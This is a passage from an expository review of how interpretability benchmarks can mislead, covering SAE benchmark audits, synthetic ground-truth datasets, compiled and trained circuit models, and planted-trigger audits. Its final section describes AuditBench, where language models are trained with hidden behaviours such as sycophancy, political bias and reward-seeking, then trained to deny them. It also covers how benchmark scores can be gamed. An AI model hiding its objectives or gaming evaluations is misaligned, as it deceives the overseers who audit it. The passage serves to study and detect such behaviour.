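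Their results also show how misleading a score can be without a floor. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because an edit with no effect gets full marks for preserving other facts and none for changing the target, which averages to about a half. A reader who assumed the scale started at zero would think the broken SAE was nearly as good as the trained one.

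### Which half of the SAE a score tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL are three of them. Another, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The remaining two switch off features and watch the effect on simple classifiers:

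- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male. The evaluator switches off the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with one classifier for each of several professions. The evaluator finds the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier, switches them off, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

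Chanin damaged a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. The first was to shuffle the decoder, so that each feature fires at the same times as before but adds another feature's direction. The second was to replace the encoder and decoder weights with random numbers and tune the firing threshold so that about as many features were active as in the original (124.5 on average, compared with 124.7). Matching the number of active features makes it less likely that this number explains any difference in score.

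| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first three scores unchanged because they depend only on when features fire. They test only the encoder, so an SAE can do well on them even if its decoder is nonsense.

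Korznikov and colleagues trained the encoder of the frozen-decoder SAE normally, and probing and automated interpretability test only the encoder. For those scores, only the frozen-encoder SAE comes close to being a null control. It did worst of the four SAEs on one-feature probing, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't an empty control either. Suppose $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $f$ is the direction of a real concept, at right angles to $r$. Training can move the decoder direction to

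$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the concept. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so $w$ contains a lot of information about the concept. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a random start has almost no chance of being within 0.8 of a given concept, which is true but doesn't rule this out. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 in the same example. Editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so the restricted SAE remained surprisingly competitive.

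The random SAE's score of about 0.74 on both probing tests is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 16,384 random features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe picks the best five. A probing score of 0.80 is only about halfway between the scores of the random SAE and the intact one, even though it is well above 0.5. Reporting scores relative to the null control would be clearer, just as MIB subtracts the score of an empty circuit. The random SAE's score probably also rises with the number of features, so a developer might raise an SAE's probing score slightly just by making it larger.

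SCR and causal editing clearly detected both kinds of damage. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but TPP's score for the intact SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so its drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is not reliable by the audit's own standard for noise.

### How large a difference needs to be

To measure noise, Chanin scored one SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so any variation in the scores must come from the evaluation itself.

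| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for a researcher who scores two SAEs once each. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2$. The true $\sigma$ is unknown, and Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs. The right cut-off for 95% confidence therefore comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, where it is 2.776:

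$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For one-feature sparse probing, $s = 0.009$, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. If a new SAE beats an old one by 0.02 on this score, and each was evaluated only once, the difference is too small to show which is better.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

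Three runs each give about $2.3\,s$, or 0.020, and five give about $1.5\,s$, or 0.013. (Chanin reports smaller multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, but these don't follow from the formula.) The gain of 0.02 would be borderline with three runs and reliable with five.

These thresholds are rough because they rely on a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. The true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard deviation also differs between SAEs, so researchers should measure it on their own. For a smaller SAE from the same collection, it was 0.004 on one-feature probing, which would put the threshold at 0.016. The formula also assumes one planned comparison, so it doesn't cover picking the best of many runs.

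Training the SAE is a larger source of uncertainty. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of the 34 measures distinguished the variants from chance with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On one-feature sparse probing, a different variant scored highest with each seed. The measures' rankings of the four variants were barely correlated (0.08 on average), though they were moderately correlated (0.44) for a set of four SAEs with much larger differences. Most new SAE designs are small changes to existing ones, and these scores are least useful for comparing such similar designs.

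### Scores that fall as training continues

For a third check, Chanin saved copies of those four more varied SAEs throughout training and scored each copy. An SAE should improve as it trains, so a good score should rise.

TPP rose in all four SAEs when the evaluator switched off 10 features, but fell in all four with 50 or more switched off. SCR fell in two of the four at its usual setting of 10, and in all four at 50 or more. In the worse of the two cases at the usual setting, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured. That total drop is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR in the table above, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

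Chanin describes this as an untrained SAE scoring higher than a trained one. That slightly overstates the result, because the analysis leaves out the copies from before training began and so only compares less training with more. It is also possible that longer training makes an SAE worse at the specific thing TPP or SCR measures, for example by spreading one concept over more features. In that case the score would be accurate but a bad guide to overall quality. To separate these explanations, we need SAEs whose quality we can measure directly.

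### Comparing scores with known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations by adding a few directions from a list of 16,384. These directions serve as the true features, so an evaluator can check how closely an SAE's decoder directions match them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and computed the rank correlation between each benchmark score and the average match. A correlation of 1 means the score puts the SAEs in the same order as the average match, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

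| Score | Correlation with match to the true features |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 16 features | 0.49 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.60 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.65 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable at its usual setting but ranks SAEs almost backwards when the evaluator switches off 500 features. Even at the usual setting, it underrates a perfect SAE. Chanin built one by giving it the true directions and the correct activations, and SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Someone optimising for SCR could therefore move away from a perfect SAE.

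TPP had no correlation with quality at its usual setting. As a negative control, Chanin also ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to learn. The correlation there should have been zero, but it was 0.42.

Sparse probing did best, but it can barely distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way because they need real language. The results for TPP and SCR are a good reason to stop using them, at least at these settings. The evidence that SCR's correlation varies between artificial datasets is weaker. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each additional dataset had only five trained SAEs.

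Measures of reconstruction had the least noise in Chanin's tests, but an SAE can reconstruct much of its input without finding most of the features. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features. Those three had learned the most common features and missed nearly all the rest.

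### Why passing is not enough

These checks catch explanations that are empty by accident or by simple design. They don't show what happens when someone tunes an empty explanation to score well. Random words normally score close to zero on comprehensiveness, but Hsia and colleagues' wrapper raised their score above that of unwrapped LIME. EVAL-X detected the single-pixel codes but not the word-count attack.

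Similarly, an SAE developer could train the encoder on the concepts in the probing datasets, so that one feature fires for each concept. The SAE would probably beat every random baseline on sparse probing, even if the language model didn't use those features and the decoder was random.

A random submission gives only a lower limit on how well an uninformative explanation can score. For a benchmark that people optimise against, the more relevant figure is the cheating baseline, which is the highest score a deliberately uninformative submission can reach when someone tunes it against the benchmark. Estimating this baseline requires someone to try to push the score of such a submission as high as possible.

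## Ground truth built into data and models

Testing a benchmark with random and damaged explanations shows how many undeserved points it awards, but not which explanation is right. To know that, designers have to build the data or the model themselves, choosing either which features determine the label or what computation the model performs. These two kinds of ground truth can differ, because a model can predict well without using the features that determine the label, as a two-variable example shows.

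### A feature that the model uses and the label ignores

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider two measurements,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where $s$ is the signal we want and $d$ is unrelated noise. Imagine one probe over a brain region with seizure activity, and another over a healthy region that picks up only the interference. The best model subtracts the second from the first:

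$$\hat{s} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The model's weights are $(1, -1)$, and it recovers the signal $s$ exactly. But $x_2$ by itself contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it only to cancel noise in another feature.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give $x_2$ any credit. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people often expect an explanation to point to features related to the outcome. A doctor who saw the healthy region highlighted might conclude that it plays a part in epilepsy.

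The opposing view starts from the model. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) uses an existing distinction between explanations that are "true to the model" and those "true to the data". Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what the model did, whereas a biologist studying which genes affect drug response cares about the data and uses the model only to study it.

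Both questions are reasonable, but only the loan applicant's is about faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to give $x_2$ some importance, because if the second probe came loose and read zero, the model would output $s + d$ instead of $s$. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no importance would provide no warning of this.

Existing methods don't divide neatly into the two camps either. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. In one case, $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1. The table compares four ways of assigning credit. Two use Shapley values, the game-theory quantity behind SHAP, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of revealing the features.

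| Rule | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley, treating a hidden feature as independent of the visible one | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley, inferring a hidden feature from the visible one | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pattern method | 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for explanations that are true to the model, and the inferring version for those that are true to the data. But the inferring version still gives $x_2$ a credit of −0.25, which is the average of its effects in the two orders of revealing the features. Revealing $x_2$ first leaves the expected output at 0, so its effect is 0. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output to 1.5, and revealing $x_2$ then lowers it to 1, an effect of −0.5.

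Only the Pattern method, an older technique for linear models, gives $x_2$ exactly zero. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, here divided by the output's variance. The output equals $s$, and $x_2$ is unrelated to $s$, so the covariance is zero. Each of these answers is correct under some definition, so it isn't enough to call a benchmark's ground truth "known" without stating the definition used.

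### Tetrominoes on a noisy background

XAI-TRIS turns the data-based definition into an image benchmark with four tasks. Each 64-by-64 image contains the T shape from Tetris, the L shape, or both, on a noisy background. The answer key is the set of pixels that the shapes can occupy.

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions but multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two.
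- In the XOR task, both shapes always appear, and the class depends on whether they are both bright, both dark, or one of each.
- In the rigid task, a single T or L appears anywhere in the image, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the model can use a pixel just outside a shape to estimate and remove some of the noise inside it, as the epilepsy model does with its second probe.

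One of the scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of all importance that falls on the key. If $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $\mathcal{F}^+$ is the set of key pixels,

$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}^+} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

Clark and colleagues chose this metric partly because a model may need only some of a shape's pixels, and an explanation that highlights just those pixels still gets the full score of 1.

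Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of classifier and found no overall winner. Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which is an edge detector, beat nearly all of them on the rigid and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the rigid task, because they had to make the shapes very prominent before the classifiers could learn it.

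The lower scores on smoothed backgrounds could mean that the methods highlight pixels the classifier ignores, or that they correctly highlight background pixels the classifier uses to cancel noise. The ground truth counts both as errors, so the score can't distinguish them. In the second case, optimising a method for XAI-TRIS would make it less faithful to the classifier.

A submission can also score very high on this benchmark by cheating. In three of the four tasks, the answer key is the same for every image because the shapes never move. A submission that always outputs those two shapes would score a perfect 1 on importance mass accuracy without using the model or the image. Clark and colleagues tested four baselines (two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself), but not this one. In the rigid task the shapes move, but a simple shape detector could find them.

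PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the Pattern method to non-linear models. It takes the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around one input, then measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output across nearby training examples. A feature that only cancels noise varies little with the output, so it gets little credit.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except that the edge filters matched or beat it on the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds. The filters lost this advantage on a second dataset, which consists of brain scans with artificial lesions that don't have sharp edges.

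This is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces the credit given to suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues also describe it as faithful to the model, which is harder to accept. In one of their examples, the best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_3$ contains only noise. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ an importance of almost zero, even though changing $x_3$ alone usually changes the classifier's output.

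They also tuned every method against the answer key. For each dataset, noise level and classifier, an automatic search chose the settings that brought the explanations closest to the key on validation images. The comparison is fair in that every method was tuned the same way. But people who want to explain a real model have no key to tune against, and they may not find settings that work as well. Using separate test images doesn't solve this when the validation and test images have the same key.

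### Exact values for an artificial dataset

Liu and colleagues tie the ground truth more closely to the model in their benchmark, XAI-Bench. They generate tabular data from a known distribution and train an ordinary model on it. Knowing the distribution lets them calculate the model's exact average output when some features are hidden, which they could only estimate on real data. This gives exact Shapley values for the model and removes the estimation error from several other scores.

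These are some of the results for a small neural network trained on moderately correlated features. Monotonicity measures whether the size of each feature's effect follows the explanation's ranking as the features are added one at a time. Higher is better for all three scores.

| Method | Match to exact Shapley values | Monotonicity | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.525 | 0.380 |
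| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.537 | 0.455 |
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.465 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.517 | 0.432 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.562 | 0.329 |

SHAPR comes closest to the exact Shapley values, as you would expect from a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features. BreakDown comes last on that measure but first on monotonicity, probably because it picks features greedily by their effect on the output, which is close to what monotonicity measures. Its monotonicity score is only slightly higher than that of random weights (0.562 against 0.525, with standard deviations of about 0.02).

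An exact calculation removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. If Shapley values poorly explain why a model refused a loan, SHAPR's score of 0.930 shows only that it approximates a poor explanation well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between realistic data and known ground truth, which they try to reduce by generating artificial versions of real datasets, including one on wine quality, with the same correlations between features.

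### Planted shapes in graphs

Research on graph neural networks shows most clearly what goes wrong when benchmark designers assume that a model uses the pattern they planted. These networks classify nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges. GNNExplainer, an early explanation method, looks for a small subgraph that drives a prediction. Its developers tested it on artificial graphs that later papers reused.

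One of these, BA-Shapes, has a random base graph of 300 nodes with 80 "houses" attached, each made of a square and a triangular roof. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one. The ground-truth explanation for any node in a house is the whole house.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that keys of this kind often mark good explanations as wrong. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises their objections, and other studies provide examples of most of them.

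A network may need only part of a planted shape to predict the right label. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, showed a trained network different parts of the graph around a node and measured how uncertain its prediction was. For shoulder nodes, the uncertainty was 0.96 when the network saw only the house and 0.93 when it saw everything within its reach. For top nodes, the house (1.21) was hardly better than the node by itself (1.25). The roof or the square alone usually gave the correct label for a shoulder node, so a method that highlights only the roof may describe the network correctly and still lose points.

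*DT+GNN* (2022) shows this more directly, because it introduces a graph network made of decision trees that people can read. On a dataset where the planted shape is a six-node cycle, the network detected nodes whose neighbours have exactly two connections. That was enough to tell the cycles from the rest of the graph, so the network did not need to recognise a whole cycle.

A network can also treat one class as the default. When *DT+GNN*'s network had to classify graphs by whether they contained a house or a cycle, it learned to recognise houses and labelled everything else a cycle. Nothing in the cycle led to the label "cycle", but the benchmark's ground truth for that label is still the cycle.

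Some answer keys are easy to recover without consulting the network. Faber and colleagues give two examples of how to do this, highlighting a node's nearest neighbours and using PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are. According to Chaszczewicz, a later study found that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the specialised methods on the original artificial datasets. These baselines are uninformative about the model by design, and they needed no tuning.

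Finally, the network may not have learned the task, or its design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the planted shape. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, warns that it isn't always easy to plant a pattern that changes a model's decisions.

Himmelhuber and colleagues found a further problem in how researchers ran these tests. GNNExplainer scores every edge, and researchers used the size of the planted shape to decide how many edges to keep, which reveals part of the correct answer. A house has six edges. GNNExplainer found 51% of the correct edges for shoulder nodes when six edges were kept, and 82% when 20 were kept. For 66% of top nodes, the network gave a different label when it saw only the six selected edges.

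One suggested remedy is to try several shapes around each node and use the one for which the network's prediction is correct and most confident. This ties the ground truth to the trained network, but it brings back the weakness of removal-based scores, because the network's behaviour on an isolated shape, such as a triangle, may not show how it handles the full graph.

### Designing a graph key with fewer loopholes

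Faber and colleagues built three new datasets to avoid these problems. In one, the network predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) uses a task of this kind and tests only nodes with a single shortest path, so no other path is equally correct. It also leaves out nodes five or more steps away, because they have no path to report. Chaszczewicz reports that no method did well on all three of Faber and colleagues' datasets.

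In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) built ShapeGGen, a generator intended to avoid the same problems at a larger scale.

1. It creates many small subgraphs, each grown around a planted shape such as a house.
2. It connects them so that every node has at least one planted shape in its immediate neighbourhood, and at most a chosen number $K$.
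3. It labels each node by how many shapes are in its neighbourhood. With $K = 2$, the network has to tell one house from two.
4. It gives each node some features that correlate with its label and some that are random.
5. It records the nodes, edges and features that make up the correct explanation.

The default dataset has more than 10,000 nodes. Agarwal and colleagues also score random explanations as a baseline. The best method for explaining node features beat that baseline by only 0.001 on their faithfulness score.

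When a graph has several valid explanations, they compare a submission with each one and keep the best match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{M \in \zeta} \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the set of valid explanations, and $P$ is the one submitted. For example, either of two chemical groups attached to a carbon ring can explain why a molecule is likely to cause mutations. Accepting any valid explanation is fairer than insisting on a single answer, but it gives full credit for one that the network did not use.

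ShapeGGen controls the data more carefully than the older datasets did, but the networks are still trained in the usual way. A network could count houses by detecting only their roofs. It could also use node features instead of the houses, because some of them correlate with the label too. To rule out both possibilities, designers would have to control what the network learns.

Different methods did best on the benchmarks that followed. SubgraphX did best on ShapeGGen's data, while gradient-based methods led on three datasets of real molecules in the same study. Chaszczewicz describes another comparison in which the best method changed with both the dataset and the type of network.

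### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, requires no training. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models). Tracr then computes weights that make a transformer run the program.

For example, a program might compute the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It first marks each character as "x" or not, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the compiled transformer, a feed-forward layer does the marking and an attention head does the averaging. Those two components are the correct circuit, and we know what each one does.

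However, compiled networks do not closely resemble trained ones. Tracr gives each variable in the program a separate space in the network's hidden vectors and sets most weights to zero. A tool could probably find the circuit by listing the components with non-zero weights, but that method would not help with an ordinary language model.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between compiling and ordinary training. It contains 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers, each trained by gradient descent to follow a circuit that the designers chose. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the collection also includes a version of the John-and-Mary task.

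The training relies on a test called an interchange intervention. Suppose a program adds three numbers by computing $u = a + b$ and then $u + c$. The designers want attention head $h$ to compute $u$, and they use the test to check whether it does.

1. They choose a base input, such as $(1, 2, 3)$, and a source input, such as $(4, 5, 6)$.
2. They run the program on the base input but replace $u$ with its value from the source input. So $u$ becomes 9 instead of 3, and the program outputs $9 + 3 = 12$.
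3. They run the network on the base input but replace the activation of head $h$ with its activation on the source input.
4. They check whether the network also outputs 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match. With $N$ for the network, $P$ for the program, $x$ for the base input and $x'$ for the source input,

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\left[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = P_{u \leftarrow u(x')}(x)\,\right]$$

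This is much more demanding than checking that the network adds correctly. A network that computed $b + c$ first might get every sum right, but none of its heads would pass the test for $a + b$. Training on these interventions, along with the ordinary task, pushes the network towards the chosen computation.

The basic test never changes the components outside the circuit, so it can miss some that affect the output. Suppose two heads outside the circuit affect the output by equal and opposite amounts. Their effects cancel, so the network passes. A tool that reported those heads would lose points, even though each one influences the output.

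The strict version closes this gap by also replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with those from the source input. The program has no corresponding variable to change, so the correct output is still the one for the base input, which is 6 in the example, and training penalises any other answer. Replacing only one of the two cancelling heads would usually change the output, so the network learns not to rely on them.

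Researchers can then score a circuit-discovery method by how many of the correct components it finds and how many wrong ones it includes. They can also use the models to check other scores, as Geng and colleagues did for their measure of held-out agreement. Researchers can use SynthSAEBench's artificial activations in a similar way to test sparse autoencoders.

### Explaining a circuit as well as finding it

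A list of a circuit's components doesn't explain what each one does. In the example, someone who knows that head $h$ is in the circuit may not know that it adds $a$ and $b$. A benchmark released in June 2026 therefore scores language-model agents on both locating and explaining circuits of this kind.

An agent may have memorised the published John-and-Mary circuit. Purpose-built circuits avoid this problem if designers generate them after the agent's training ends.

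Marking the explanations is harder than marking a list of components, because correct answers can differ in wording and detail. "The head adds the first two numbers" and "the head keeps a running total" describe the same behaviour in the example but make different predictions for longer inputs. If a language model marks the explanations, it may give too much credit to vague answers that fit many programs. One way to check would be to submit the same vague explanation for every circuit and see how many points it gets.

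### When several answers are correct

Designers can remove some ambiguity by building better models. Suppose two heads both compute $u$, and the network adds $c$ to whichever copy is larger. As long as the sums are positive, switching off either head leaves every answer unchanged, so each head alone seems to be the complete circuit. Strict training on a circuit that contains only one of the heads would discourage this redundancy, because replacing the other head's copy with a larger value would change the output.

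But ordinary networks contain duplicates. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name-mover heads are switched off. Training duplicates away gives a benchmark a clearer answer key, but the benchmark then doesn't show how well a method works when duplicates are present. Designers could instead build in known backups and list every acceptable circuit. The infection task involves the same compromise, since it leaves out nodes with two shortest paths, which are the cases where a real user would be unsure.

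Another kind of ambiguity comes from the definition of an explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) studies explanations defined as the smallest subgraph that still gets the same label. It shows that one prediction may have several such explanations, and that classifiers with different rules can share them. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has any edges, and another whether every node has a neighbour. In a graph that satisfies both rules, any single edge with its two nodes is a smallest explanation for either classifier. We can't tell from the explanation which rule the classifier used, however carefully someone built the model.

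Designers also have to choose how much detail an explanation must give and what question it should answer. Building ground truth into the data or model can't settle, for example, whether a suppressor variable deserves credit. Designers can only state their choice, so that readers know what a high score means.

### Whether the results transfer

Methods that do well on models built with a known ground truth may do badly on models that people actually use. Building more realistic models can narrow this gap. InterpBench's models are closer to ordinary transformers than Tracr's are, and future ones could be larger, solve harder tasks or mix several computations in the same components.

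All of these models follow a program that someone wrote in advance, but a language model trained on ordinary text may contain no such short program. Researchers can't check directly whether a benchmark's results transfer to ordinary models, because the correct explanations for those models are unknown. Testing on a wide range of built models gives indirect evidence. A method that fails on simple known circuits is unlikely to do better on unknown ones, though success on known circuits is weaker evidence that the method will work elsewhere. Planting a single known behaviour in an ordinary language model is more realistic, but it leaves the rest of the computation unknown.

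### Fitting the generator

A public generator lets developers produce unlimited test cases with known answers. They can tune a method's settings to match those answers, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, or train a tool on them. With InterpBench, for example, a developer could train a classifier to recognise circuit components from statistics of their weights. Strict training discourages every component outside the circuit from affecting the output, which might leave traces in the weights that don't exist in ordinary networks. The classifier would then score well on InterpBench without being able to analyse other networks.

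Generating new models for each test stops developers from memorising particular answers, but they can still learn patterns in the generator's output. The fixed tetromino positions in XAI-TRIS are an extreme case, because the answer key stays the same for any number of new images. Designers can vary the programs, training procedures and network shapes that the generator uses, and keep some of those variations private. That makes shortcuts harder to find, though a tool may still exploit whatever all the variations have in common.

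## Planting a hidden behaviour and asking whether a tool finds it

Planted-behaviour models provide part of an answer key, because designers know which behaviour they trained in. An investigator, who may be a person or a language-model agent, doesn't know it and looks for it with and without the tool under test. The tool's score is its uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = \Pr(\text{found} \mid \text{tool}) - \Pr(\text{found} \mid \text{no tool})$$

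Most of the tricks that raise removal-based scores would not work here, because the benchmark doesn't compute the score from the explanation and so a wrapper has no formula to exploit. A random explanation gives the investigator no useful information, so its uplift should be about zero, and a misleading one can push the uplift below zero.

However, a tool can be useful without being faithful, since it may only help the investigator ask better questions. The score also excludes anything true that the tool reveals about the rest of the model. Most importantly for gaming, a tool might find the behaviour by detecting traces left by the planting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses uplift as its own measure but says it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that weren't planted.

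### Triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. Each trigger makes the classifier give a wrong label, which they had chosen at random. There were four triggers of each type:

- A small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face, for example, produces the label "bullfrog".
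- A visual style applied to the whole image. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jelly beans becomes a "ruler".
- An ordinary object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork produces the label "cicada".

The first test was an easy version of the task. Each of 16 attribution methods received an image that already contained a pasted trigger, and was scored on how well its heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task, because they wouldn't have such an image.

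Feature-synthesis methods can look for a trigger without an example image that contains it. They generate pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen label. If a fork was planted as the trigger for "cicada", a picture generated for "cicada" should ideally look like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people identified no more than 50% of the triggers with any single method, and no method could reveal the style triggers. People who saw pictures from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

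The multiple-choice format probably inflates the tools' scores. A picture with vague prongs may be enough for someone to pick "fork" from a list, but not to think of forks unprompted. The best performers included the two new methods and the older one they build on, which Casper had helped to develop. There is no sign that the team tuned the test to favour these methods, but the same people chose the triggers, the methods and the questions.

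The triggers also differed in strength. The pasted pictures and styles changed the label in 82% to 100% of test images, but the ordinary objects did so in only 31% to 43%. When a tool fails to reveal the fork, it may be because the classifier barely learned it. Casper and colleagues also worry that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, because they tend to be unusually strong associations. Their 12 triggers are public, so developers can now tune their tools to find them, though a 2024 competition added secret ones.

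### From human teams to AuditBench

The same design works for language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 "auditing game" in which teams of people looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The model had learned to pursue high reward in training by means its developers didn't want, and three of the four teams discovered this. But human teams are hard to recruit, and each can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

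AuditBench replaces the teams with an agent that can repeat the audit any number of times. It has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic.

There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. All four then received weaker or stronger training not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that, before this training, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger training, these figures fell to about 2% and 1%.

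The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model decides whether any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

| What the investigator can use | Success |
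|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways to prompt the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus forced openings in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus simulated user messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The first of the three unusual prompts supplies the opening words of the model's answer (a forced opening), the second has the model write the user's next message, and the third has it continue a piece of text outside the chat format. In the batch versions, an assistant model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts of the same kind and returns all the results at once. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations, which should make its answers more honest.

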